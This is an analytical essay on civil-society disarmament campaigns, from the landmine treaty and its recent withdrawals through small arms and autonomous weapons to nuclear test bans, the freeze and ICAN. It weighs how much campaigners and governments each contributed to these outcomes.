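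An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on, touches or comes near it. Armies lay mines to slow an enemy or protect a position, and the mines can stay dangerous for decades after the war. By the early 1990s, tens of millions were in the ground in Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia and dozens of other countries.

### From six organisations to a treaty

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already limited where armies could lay mines. But armies could still keep mines, and the rules on them did not originally apply to civil wars, which produced many of the victims.

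The International Campaign to Ban Landmines had a single demand, a complete ban, but it was a coalition from the start. Six organisations launched it in October 1992. The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists them as Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Most of them worked mainly on other problems, such as human rights or medical care, and kept meeting people whom mines had injured.

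Jody Williams coordinated the campaign and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, describes a deliberately loose structure with no secretariat or central office. Members met to agree on a strategy and then decided for themselves how to pursue it in their own countries. They kept in touch mostly by telephone and fax, and because fax was still new, people answered faxes sooner than letters. By 1999 the campaign had more than 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries.

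National campaigns won some early restrictions. In 1992 the US Congress suspended exports of antipersonnel mines at the urging of Senator Patrick Leahy, and in 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban the weapon.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which treats the wounded in wars and usually avoids public campaigns, supplied much of the medical evidence. In 1991 its surgeon Robin Coupland and a colleague described 757 mine victims from two of its hospitals. People who had stepped on a buried mine always needed an amputation, and they used the most blood and operating time. In 1994 the president of the Red Cross called for a ban. Two years later the organisation published a study of 26 conflicts, written by a retired British brigadier, which found that antipersonnel mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome.

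Governments spent 1995 and early 1996 reviewing the CCW. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a ban, and in May 1996 they agreed only on tighter limits. But during the final weeks of the review, the campaign brought together a group of governments that wanted to go further. Canada offered to host an October meeting for them.

At the end of that meeting in Ottawa, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited the other governments to negotiate a complete ban and return to sign it in December 1997. According to Williams, even the governments most in favour of a ban were horrified, because they had come to discuss how to work towards a treaty and now had a year to write one.

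Canada also avoided the two existing forums for such talks, the CCW and the UN-linked Conference on Disarmament, because both work by consensus. Any government that accepted the aim of a total ban could join the new talks, and governments that opposed a ban couldn't stop the others from negotiating one.

Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty, which governments discussed in Vienna in February 1997 and at later meetings in Bonn and Brussels. The ban also gained support from Princess Diana, who walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola that January, and from the new governments elected in Britain and France that spring.

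About ninety governments negotiated the final text in Oslo in September. The United States wanted an exception for Korea, where its mines helped defend the South, a long delay, and an exemption for some mines that protect antitank mines. The other governments refused, and the Oslo rules allowed a two-thirds majority to outvote the United States. Williams thinks this may have been the first time that negotiators produced a treaty stronger than the draft they started from.

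The treaty came into force in March 1999. Its members must immediately stop using, making and trading antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years to clear their land, although many have asked for more time to finish clearing.

### What the campaign did and what governments did

Members of the campaign fitted artificial limbs, cleared fields and ran clinics, so they knew more about the harm from mines than most defence ministries did. They also shared news so quickly that, Williams says, they often heard about a change in one government's position before other governments did. Diplomats could ask them which countries were wavering. Campaigners could also criticise a government's ministers in the press, or criticise its allies, which its own civil servants would have found hard to do.

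A campaign cannot sign a treaty, order an army to destroy its mines, or expect foreign ministers to attend a conference it calls. Canada acted as a champion state, a government that adopts a campaign's demand and presses other governments to accept it. It publicly set a deadline, which forced governments that claimed to support a ban to act or explain why they would not. Austria's diplomats, who were used to writing treaties, turned the demand into legal language.

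The campaign and governments still depend on each other. The treaty has no inspectorate, so since 1998 the campaign has collected most of the evidence on whether members comply. Its 2025 report lists nine governments and the Holy See among the funders of this work, so some of the governments it monitors help pay for it. Governments also pay for most of the clearance, aid for victims and safety education, which cost $1.07 billion worldwide in 2024.

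### Did campaigners or middle-sized states bring about the ban?

In a 1998 article, the political scientist Richard Price gave campaigners most of the credit. Governments had treated mines as ordinary weapons for decades, and private organisations were the first to demand a total ban. Price argued that they also reversed the burden of proof. Before the campaign, critics had to show that mines did too much harm, but by 1996 governments that wanted to keep mines had to show that they needed them.

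Other scholars, including Ronald Behringer, credit the treaty to middle powers, countries such as Canada and Norway that have diplomatic influence but are not among the strongest militarily. The timing favours this view. The CCW review ended without a ban after more than three years of campaigning, yet a treaty followed within nineteen months. Canada had decided to stop looking for consensus, whereas the campaign had not suddenly become much stronger in the summer of 1996.

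Both views also have to allow for the end of the Cold War. Before 1990, Canada and Norway would have been much less willing to negotiate a weapons ban over American objections, and armies in Europe still expected to need minefields against a Soviet invasion.

Williams, who had every reason to emphasise the campaign, concludes that neither side could have achieved the ban without the other. This is probably right, but some participants would have been easier to replace than others. Belgium, Norway and Austria were also keen on a ban, and one of them might have issued a similar challenge later if Canada had not. No other network had members in so many countries, although the Red Cross could have done part of the work. The campaign was therefore probably necessary for a ban in the 1990s. But it consisted of more than a thousand organisations, so its success is little evidence that one of them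 could have managed alone.

### Why landmines were a favourable target

Landmine victims were easy to photograph, and the cause of their injuries was obvious without statistical analysis. Many were children or farmers hurt long after the fighting had ended, so armies could not easily describe their injuries as an unavoidable part of winning.

Armies could also manage without antipersonnel mines. The treaty does not ban mines that only a vehicle can set off, or explosives that a soldier fires by remote control on seeing an enemy. Many commanders valued these kinds most, so leaving them out made the ban easier to accept. Mines could cost as little as three dollars each, so few companies depended on selling them. The manufacturers could make something else, which put the campaign in a better position than the protest groups Gamson studied that tried to displace their opponents.

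The rule was simple. A government either has antipersonnel mines or it does not, and a journalist or aid worker who finds a new one can recognise it. A limit on how many mines an army may lay, or how long they may stay active, would have been much harder to check.

Finally, the treaty could do a lot of good without the great powers. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined, but a farmer in Mozambique is safer once somebody has cleared the mines from local fields, whoever else has signed. The same would not be true of a weapon that one country could use to devastate many others. Campaigners later used the same method to win a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

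### What has happened to membership, stockpiles, production and casualties

The treaty began with 122 signatories and had 166 members in 2025. One more country then joined and five withdrew, leaving 162 members in November 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which presents the campaign's latest yearly report.

The treaty's clearest success is with stockpiles. Ninety-four members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 157 of the 162 members report having none left. Greece and Ukraine both missed their destruction deadlines by more than a decade. Countries outside the treaty probably still hold tens of millions of mines, with the largest stock in Russia.

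Production has also fallen a long way. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 of them had stopped by 2025, including four that never joined the treaty. That year the International Campaign to Ban Landmines counted 12 countries that were producing mines or had not ruled it out. A year later the count was 15, and Human Rights Watch names India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea as the apparently active producers.

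The campaign set out to reduce casualties, but its results there are much less clear. Its researchers recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013, the lowest figure. The number then rose above 8,000 in 2016 and has gone up and down since. It was 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025, the highest since 2020. Common Dreams' *'Truly Barbaric'* (2025) gives a total of 165,724 recorded casualties from 1999 to 2024.

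These numbers are a poor measure of the treaty's effect. They include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty doesn't cover. In 2024 the largest group, 2,077 people, were victims of improvised mines. These are usually made by armed groups, which cannot join a treaty between states. Researchers also missed many victims in the early years, so the true fall between 1999 and 2013 may have been larger than recorded.

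Myanmar and Syria accounted for about half of the landmine casualties in 2025, and neither has joined the mine ban treaty. In Myanmar, both the army and the militias fighting it lay mines. Syria's total rose by more than half, to 1,602. Many Syrians were returning to contaminated land after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, as the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) explains.

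The treaty has done more for countries at peace. By late 2026, 32 members had cleared all the minefields they knew of, including Croatia, which finished that March. But clearance has been slow elsewhere. In 2025, 32 members still had clearance deadlines ahead of them, and 26 of these had been working on clearance for at least twenty years.

Nobody can say how many people the ban has saved, because that depends on how many of the 55 million mines armies would have laid, and many would have stayed in warehouses. But the treaty probably prevented many deaths and injuries, since casualties fell until 2013, mines were cleared, and the legal trade in them almost disappeared. If so, the campaign reduced the danger considerably but did not remove it.

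### Why five countries left the treaty

No country had left the treaty before 2025. On 18 March that year, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing, and Finland's government announced two weeks later that it would do the same. The four ministers said that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in using new weapons. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a country gives notice, unless that country is at war. All five had left by 20 February 2026.

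Three of the five armies had recently said they could do without antipersonnel mines. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces did not regard them as a critical and necessary capability. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's forces argued that other weapons were far more efficient, that mines did little against armoured units, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take too many soldiers. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty, but three months later its government announced that it wanted to leave.

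These assessments suggest that the governments left largely for political reasons, such as showing resolve to Russia and to their own voters. But armies in the region did have a recent reason to think mines were useful, because dense Russian minefields had badly slowed a Ukrainian offensive in 2023. Those minefields also contained many antivehicle mines, though, which treaty members may lay.

Ukraine could not withdraw, because the treaty does not let a country leave while it is at war. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty until the war with Russia ended, arguing that the invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it had joined. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that the treaty has no provision for suspension and bans mines "under any circumstances". The campaign also reports that Ukrainians have been making mines with 3D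 printers and dropping them from drones. The United States sent Ukraine antipersonnel mines in late 2024, although US policy at the time ruled out such transfers.

Two of the countries that left the treaty plan to rebuild their stocks. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026. That is more than a quarter of what all the treaty's members have destroyed since 1999. Finland, which destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, plans to start making a million new ones in 2028.

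The treaty worked without the great powers as long as its members did not expect one of those powers to invade. After Russia attacked a neighbour, Russia's absence from the treaty became a reason for other countries to leave. Even so, only countries near Russia have withdrawn, and Lebanon joined during an armed conflict. Campaigners need to defend a weapons ban long after governments have signed it, and they may fail if members face a military threat that campaigners cannot reduce.

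### Small arms

Rifles, pistols and machine guns kill far more people than landmines do. In 1999 hundreds of organisations formed the International Action Network on Small Arms, hoping to repeat the success of the landmine treaty. Nobody proposed to ban guns, however, because police forces, armies, hunters and sports shooters all use them legally. The network instead had several aims, including stricter export controls, marking guns so that investigators could trace them, destroying surplus weapons and reducing private ownership in some countries.

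In July 2001 governments met at the United Nations to discuss the illegal trade in small arms, and they again had to agree by consensus. The United States rejected any limit on civilian ownership. It also rejected a ban, which many African countries wanted, on supplying armed groups fighting governments. The conference produced a Programme of Action, which is not legally binding. A follow-up conference in 2006 ended without agreement on how to strengthen it.

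Campaigners did better after they narrowed their demand. In 2003 Amnesty International, Oxfam and the small arms network began campaigning for a treaty on international arms sales. Britain and six other countries took the idea to the UN General Assembly in 2006. Negotiations under a consensus rule failed in 2012, when the United States asked for more time, and again in March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. A few days later, supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, and 154 countries voted for it.

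The resulting Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to refuse a sale if they know the weapons would be used for genocide or certain other serious crimes. In less clear cases, they have to judge the risk themselves. The treaty covers tanks and warships as well as guns, but it doesn't limit how many weapons a country may make, buy or own. Britain and France, both members, kept selling arms to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen. More than 110 countries have joined, but Russia and India have not, and the United States signed without ratifying.

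The small arms campaign had many of the same kinds of members as the landmine campaign, and its champion states also found a way around the consensus rule. It achieved much less, mainly because nearly every government considers small arms essential and they have a large legal market. The network's long list of demands made its task harder, but choosing only one would not have removed the main obstacle.

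### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

An autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In 2009 four academics founded a small organisation, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, to warn about such weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that the issue gained wide attention only after a larger and better-connected organisation, Human Rights Watch, took it up. In October 2012 several organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which launched publicly in London in April 2013.

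The people behind the new campaign knew the landmine method well. Human Rights Watch had helped to found both campaigns, and Williams was among the new one's early supporters. Mary Wareham, its first coordinator, had worked on the landmine treaty in Oslo. The campaign grew into a coalition of more than 250 organisations. If it has achieved less than the landmine campaign, inexperience is probably not the reason.

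It also had an encouraging precedent in 1995, when CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before any army had widely used them. A consensus forum can therefore agree to ban a new weapon. But armies did not need blinding lasers, and they kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs.

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. At their review conference in December 2021, most wanted to start negotiating new rules, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel prevented it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). In response, campaigners suggested holding talks outside the CCW, as countries had done for landmines.

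In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross called on governments to agree on a treaty by the end of 2026. The next month, supporters took the issue to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where no country has a veto. The committee has voted on a resolution every year since then:

| Year | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 |
| 2024 | 161 |
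| 2025 | 156 |
| 2026 | 163 |

Resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, and supporting one is much easier than giving up a weapon. Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that in 2024 a few states, most of them with an interest in developing autonomous weapons, weakened the text so that it would not start negotiations. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the one in 2025.

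Support for a binding treaty has nevertheless grown. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries in favour of new law in 2021, and more than 100 called for it in 2026. This is good evidence that the campaign and its allies have persuaded governments, but few of those governments make advanced weapons.

A group of government experts completed its report on possible rules on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called it significantly watered down. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike.

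This left the CCW's next review conference, in November 2026, as the last chance to meet the Secretary-General's deadline. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

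The talks ended before dawn on 21 November with a much weaker result. Countries agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument", and to decide later whether it should be legally binding. They must adopt it by consensus, so Russia or any of the other 127 members can block it. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign called the agreement a "watered-down mandate".

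Russia led the opposition, but other countries also had reservations. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, says that the United States hesitated to accept binding rules, and that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. If Russia had dropped its objections, the conference might have agreed to negotiate, but several countries that develop these weapons would probably have tried to weaken the result.

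Autonomous weapons lack most of the features that made landmines easier to ban. Armies see them as increasingly valuable, especially since drones came to dominate the war in Ukraine, where an autonomous drone can keep attacking after jamming has cut off its operator. Autonomous weapons also have fewer identifiable victims, because investigators often can't tell from wreckage whether a person or a computer chose the target. The rule is harder to write too, because some air defence systems have long been able to fire at incoming missiles automatically, and a manufacturer could make a remotely controlled drone autonomous by changing its software. The campaign against autonomous weapons therefore wants to ban some and regulate others, which is more complicated than banning them all.

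The governments that want a treaty could still leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves. Norway did this for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and more than 90 countries signed a ban in December 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said at the November conference that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, while the United States had suggested spending five years agreeing on a mandate. Austria and its six partners could issue a challenge like Canada's, but none of them had by the end of the conference.

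A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably begin without Russia, the United States and most of the other leading developers. This mattered less for landmines, because members could make their own people safer by clearing their own land. A country that gives up autonomous weapons gets no comparable protection from another country's drones. Supporters hope that a treaty would influence even governments that refuse to join, and the landmine ban offers some evidence for this. The United States stayed outside the ban but stopped producing antipersonnel mines, and in 2014 it gave up using them except in Korea. But without a treaty obligation, each new president could change the policy. Donald Trump relaxed it in 2020. Joe Biden restored it in 2022, then departed from it in 2024 by sending mines to Ukraine.

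## What have campaigns against nuclear weapons achieved?

The landmine treaty could do a lot of good without the great powers, because its members had mines of their own to destroy. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they include the strongest military powers in the world. A campaign can make these weapons less dangerous only if at least some of the nine change what they do. Campaigners helped to bring about such a change in 1963, when most nuclear testing in the open air ended. Two later campaigns, for a freeze in the 1980s and for a worldwide ban since 2007, asked for much more and had less direct effect.

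### Fallout in milk and teeth

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Radioactive dust, or fallout, reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. Burr and Montford (2003) count 231 American, Soviet and British atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents.

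In 1957 the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. In its first newspaper advertisement, 48 prominent Americans asked all countries to stop testing nuclear weapons immediately. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban from more than 9,000 scientists.

The harm soon became easier for ordinary people to understand. The body treats strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, much like calcium. Strontium-90 fell on pasture, cows ate it, and children who drank the milk absorbed it into their bones and teeth. Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. According to Washington University in St. Louis, they handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and collected almost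 15,000 teeth in the first year. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) put the eventual total at 320,000.

By 1963, the survey results available to politicians covered children born in the early 1950s. They already showed a rise in strontium-90, and the son of Louise Reiss, the survey's director, remembers President Kennedy telephoning her in the spring of 1962. But people often exaggerate what the survey had shown by then. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity to understand* reports that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950, and that the findings led to the test ban treaty. Children born in 1963 did not start losing their baby teeth until about 1969.

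Women Strike for Peace began with a one-day strike on 1 November 1961, after the Soviet Union and the United States had both resumed testing. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) gives the usual estimate of 50,000 women in 60 cities, a figure the group's historian could not verify. Many of the women belonged to SANE and found its male leaders too slow. They used the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison", lobbied Congress constantly, and wore hats and white gloves to demonstrations. They kept no membership lists that anti-communist investigators could demand. When a congressional committee summoned 14 of them in December 1962, supporters filled the room with children and gave the witnesses roses.

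Cousins played a very different role, carrying private messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. *Looking Back*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes how Cousins met Khrushchev in December 1962 and again in April 1963, each time after talking to Kennedy. At the second meeting, Khrushchev was angry about a dispute over inspections, and Cousins persuaded him that it was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then suggested that Kennedy give a major speech on peace, and helped to draft it. Kennedy gave the speech on 10 June. Khrushchev praised it, and negotiators agreed on a treaty within seven weeks.

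Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later said that Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, not the government's own arms controllers, deserved the credit for persuading Kennedy. Wiesner was one of those arms controllers, so he could have claimed some of the credit himself. But a treaty also needed Khrushchev's agreement and a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

### Why governments stopped the fallout and kept the weapons

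SANE wanted to end all nuclear tests as a first step towards disarmament. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban in 1958 but failed, mainly because they could not agree on how to check for underground tests. Instruments can detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but a small one underground can look like an earthquake, so American officials wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They first asked for 20 visits a year, and by 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

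Part of this dispute rested on a mistake. In January 1959 American scientists announced that underground tests were much harder to tell apart from earthquakes than experts had thought. The scientists had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for years.

A treaty that allowed underground tests needed no inspectors, and the armed forces could accept it because it let them go on developing weapons. This major victory for the campaigners closely resembled a compromise suggested in 1959 by one of their opponents, John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission and wanted to keep testing. The American military chiefs supported the treaty only after the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring.

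Both superpowers had other reasons to sign. Kennedy hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China not to build a bomb, and Khrushchev worried about West Germany getting one. The documents that Burr and Montford collected also show that public opinion mattered inside the US government. In 1954 President Eisenhower complained to his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

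The three countries signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. According to EBSCO, the Nobel committee announced Pauling's peace prize on the day the treaty took effect. France and China refused to sign, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. But the superpowers had produced most of the fallout, so the amount reaching people still fell sharply. An American government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States alone. Many more people would probably have died if the large tests had continued.

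The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did almost nothing to limit the weapons themselves. The superpowers moved their tests underground, and the number of warheads in the world roughly doubled by 1986. The treaty also removed the campaigners' most persuasive argument, the danger of fallout. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* links the fall in public pressure to the end of this worry. A treaty banning all nuclear tests was not adopted until 1996, and it still has not come into force.

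Campaigners were probably necessary for a treaty as early as 1963, because without them leaders would have had much less reason to take political risks over fallout. It is harder to argue that any one organisation was necessary. SANE, Women Strike for Peace, Pauling and the St. Louis survey reached different audiences, and similar groups were campaigning in Britain, Japan and elsewhere. Cousins was the hardest to replace, mostly because he knew both Kennedy and Khrushchev.

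### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1979 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg was looking for a demand that rival peace groups could share. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she first suggested a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad, then dropped the second. Several groups were already asking the United States to stop building nuclear weapons, but Forsberg asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying them, which she thought most Americans would support.

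She was right about public opinion. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found that about 72% of Americans supported a freeze. On 12 June 1982 supporters rallied in New York. Wittner puts the crowd at nearly a million people, and Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* puts it at 750,000. That autumn, about a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze, in ten states and dozens of cities and counties. It won in nine of the ten states. Hundreds of national organisations endorsed it, including the main churches and 25 trade unions. The campaign had a single demand and a wide range of supporters, as did Friends of the Earth's later campaign for its climate bill.

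President Ronald Reagan, who was carrying out a large nuclear build-up, treated the campaign as a serious threat. His aide Robert McFarlane led a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies who travelled the country speaking against it. Reagan said foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, though the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it.

The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The victory was limited, because the resolution did not bind the president, and members had added a clause to end the freeze if reductions in weapons did not follow. Three weeks later the House released money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have prevented. The Senate rejected the resolution in October, and the superpowers never negotiated a freeze.

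The freeze campaign had more effect on spending. In December 1982 Congress held up money for producing the MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) called this the first defeat for a modern president over a major weapons programme and credited the campaign, but many members of Congress also disliked Reagan's plan to put the missiles close together. Congress eventually paid for 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted.

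Campaigners against the American supersonic airliner had won by persuading Congress to stop paying for it. Congress could refuse money for one missile in the same way, but it could not make the president negotiate a nuclear freeze or make the Soviet Union agree to one. Reagan won re-election in 1984, and the press lost interest in the freeze. The historian Bradford Martin argues that lacking a militant wing also hurt the campaign, because politicians could more easily adopt its language without conceding much. This fits some research on radical flanks, but more militant protest probably would not have changed the mind of a president who had just won 49 states.

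### Who deserves credit for the arms control of the 1980s?

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It required their countries to destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Historians disagree about how much protesters contributed to the treaty.

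Wittner gives the campaigns much of the credit. In April 1982, a few weeks after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, during large protests in America and Europe, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner emphasises the protests in Western Europe, where the United States planned to put new missiles.

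Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, also found statistical evidence that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant reason for American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War. This does not show that protest led to agreements, because a president can open talks to calm the public and then make an offer that the other side is sure to refuse.

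In November 1981, weeks after hundreds of thousands of West Europeans had marched against planned American missiles, Reagan offered to cancel the missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Many people thought he was responding to the protests. Some of his advisers liked the offer because they expected the Soviet Union to reject it, and it did. Six years later Gorbachev accepted much the same terms. Protest may have influenced Reagan's offer, but it can't explain why the Soviet Union changed its answer.

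Other historians point to Reagan's own beliefs. *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Lettow, 2006) describes his efforts to eliminate the possibility of nuclear war. Melvyn Leffler argues in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) that Reagan's empathy and willingness to talk mattered more than his military build-up. Inside Story describes a war game on 1 March 1982 in which Reagan watched a map of the United States turn red under simulated Soviet strikes. Only weeks later, he said in a radio address for the first time that nobody could win a nuclear war. The war game, as well as the freeze campaign, could have prompted that statement.

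According to the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, the political scientist Beth Fischer dates Reagan's greater willingness to negotiate to a speech in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev came to power. If she is right, Gorbachev cannot have caused the change. But the speech came at the start of an election year and two months after a NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet leaders, so its timing does not show whether protest, the election or fear of war had the most influence.

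The historian James Cameron doubts that the government changed its aims. In *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of the separate talks on long-range weapons, he argues that American officials consistently sought an advantage over the Soviet Union. After a backlash against the build-up, they began to describe their plans in terms of "strategic stability", which usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. They then used the talks to cut the Soviet missiles they feared most, while protecting American strengths. On this account, public pressure affected how the government presented its policy much more than it affected its aims.

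Protest probably helps to explain why the Reagan administration, which distrusted arms control, was making offers as early as 1981. It explains the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles much less well, because the freeze campaign had faded by then. Gorbachev wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race, and in February 1987 he stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles must also limit Reagan's missile defence programme. Protesters may have influenced him too. He met many of them, and said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups, but he said this to an American newspaper when he had good reason to please the Western public.

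Wittner also writes that the freeze campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. The superpowers had largely stopped testing and building nuclear weapons by then, but the collapse of the Soviet Union had removed most of the reason to continue. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and kept out the American missiles that NATO later traded away for them. Supporters hoped reductions would follow a freeze, but the campaign may have helped bring about a better agreement than the freeze it asked for.

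### ICAN and a treaty without nuclear-armed states

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in Australia in 2007, modelled on the landmine campaign. It is a coalition of several hundred organisations that wanted a treaty banning nuclear weapons completely, even if the countries that had them refused to join.

Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, food supplies and hospitals. The Red Cross warned that nobody could give adequate help to the survivors. Austria then wrote a pledge to work towards a ban, and more than 120 countries supported it. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to begin negotiations in which no country would have a veto. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted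 against it. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, and the treaty came into force in January 2021.

The treaty bans developing, testing, making, owning and using nuclear weapons, or threatening to use them. It also bans members from hosting another country's nuclear weapons. By late 2026 it had 75 members, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, because their governments believe the weapons protect them from attack, and a country that gave them up could not be sure its rivals would do the same. To join, NATO members and Japan would have to stop relying on American nuclear weapons for their defence. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they never intended to join.

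Holding talks without the nuclear-armed countries was probably the only way to get a complete ban, since they would have blocked or weakened it. But their absence limits the treaty much more than missing countries limited the 1963 test ban, which included the countries that produced most of the fallout. No country that now has nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so it has not yet led any member to dismantle a warhead. South Africa, a member, built six nuclear weapons but dismantled them around 1990, long before the treaty existed.

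Earlier attempts to control nuclear technology suggest that powerful states join agreements when they expect to benefit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues on this question. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology in 1946 because it saw the plan as a way to keep the United States ahead. The superpowers later supported the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. By then each could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb.

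### Does the ban put pressure on countries that stay outside it?

Supporters argue that the ban makes nuclear weapons shameful. Most countries had rejected chemical and biological weapons before many of the stocks were gone. A clear rule can also discourage banks from lending to manufacturers, or help politicians who want to remove foreign weapons from their country. ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, says the treaty increases the pressure on nuclear-armed states and their allies, according to PeaceLink's *Proibizione armi nucleari*.

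Parke also gave two recent examples, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. In late 2026, around the time of the treaty's first review conference, Britain opened an inquiry into the treatment of veterans of its nuclear tests, and France expanded compensation for people harmed by its own tests. The treaty may have affected the timing, but British veterans had been campaigning for decades, and neither decision reduced the number of weapons.

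Critics say that the treaty changes nothing, or that it puts pressure on the wrong countries. Campaigners can criticise nuclear weapons freely in Britain and France, but not in North Korea, and hardly at all in Russia or China. If shaming governments worked only in democracies, it could leave those countries at a disadvantage, but so far there is little sign that it works anywhere. France announced in March 2026 that it would increase its number of warheads, and Britain has raised the limit on the size of its stockpile. Supporters can reply that governments might have built even more without the treaty, but nobody has shown this.

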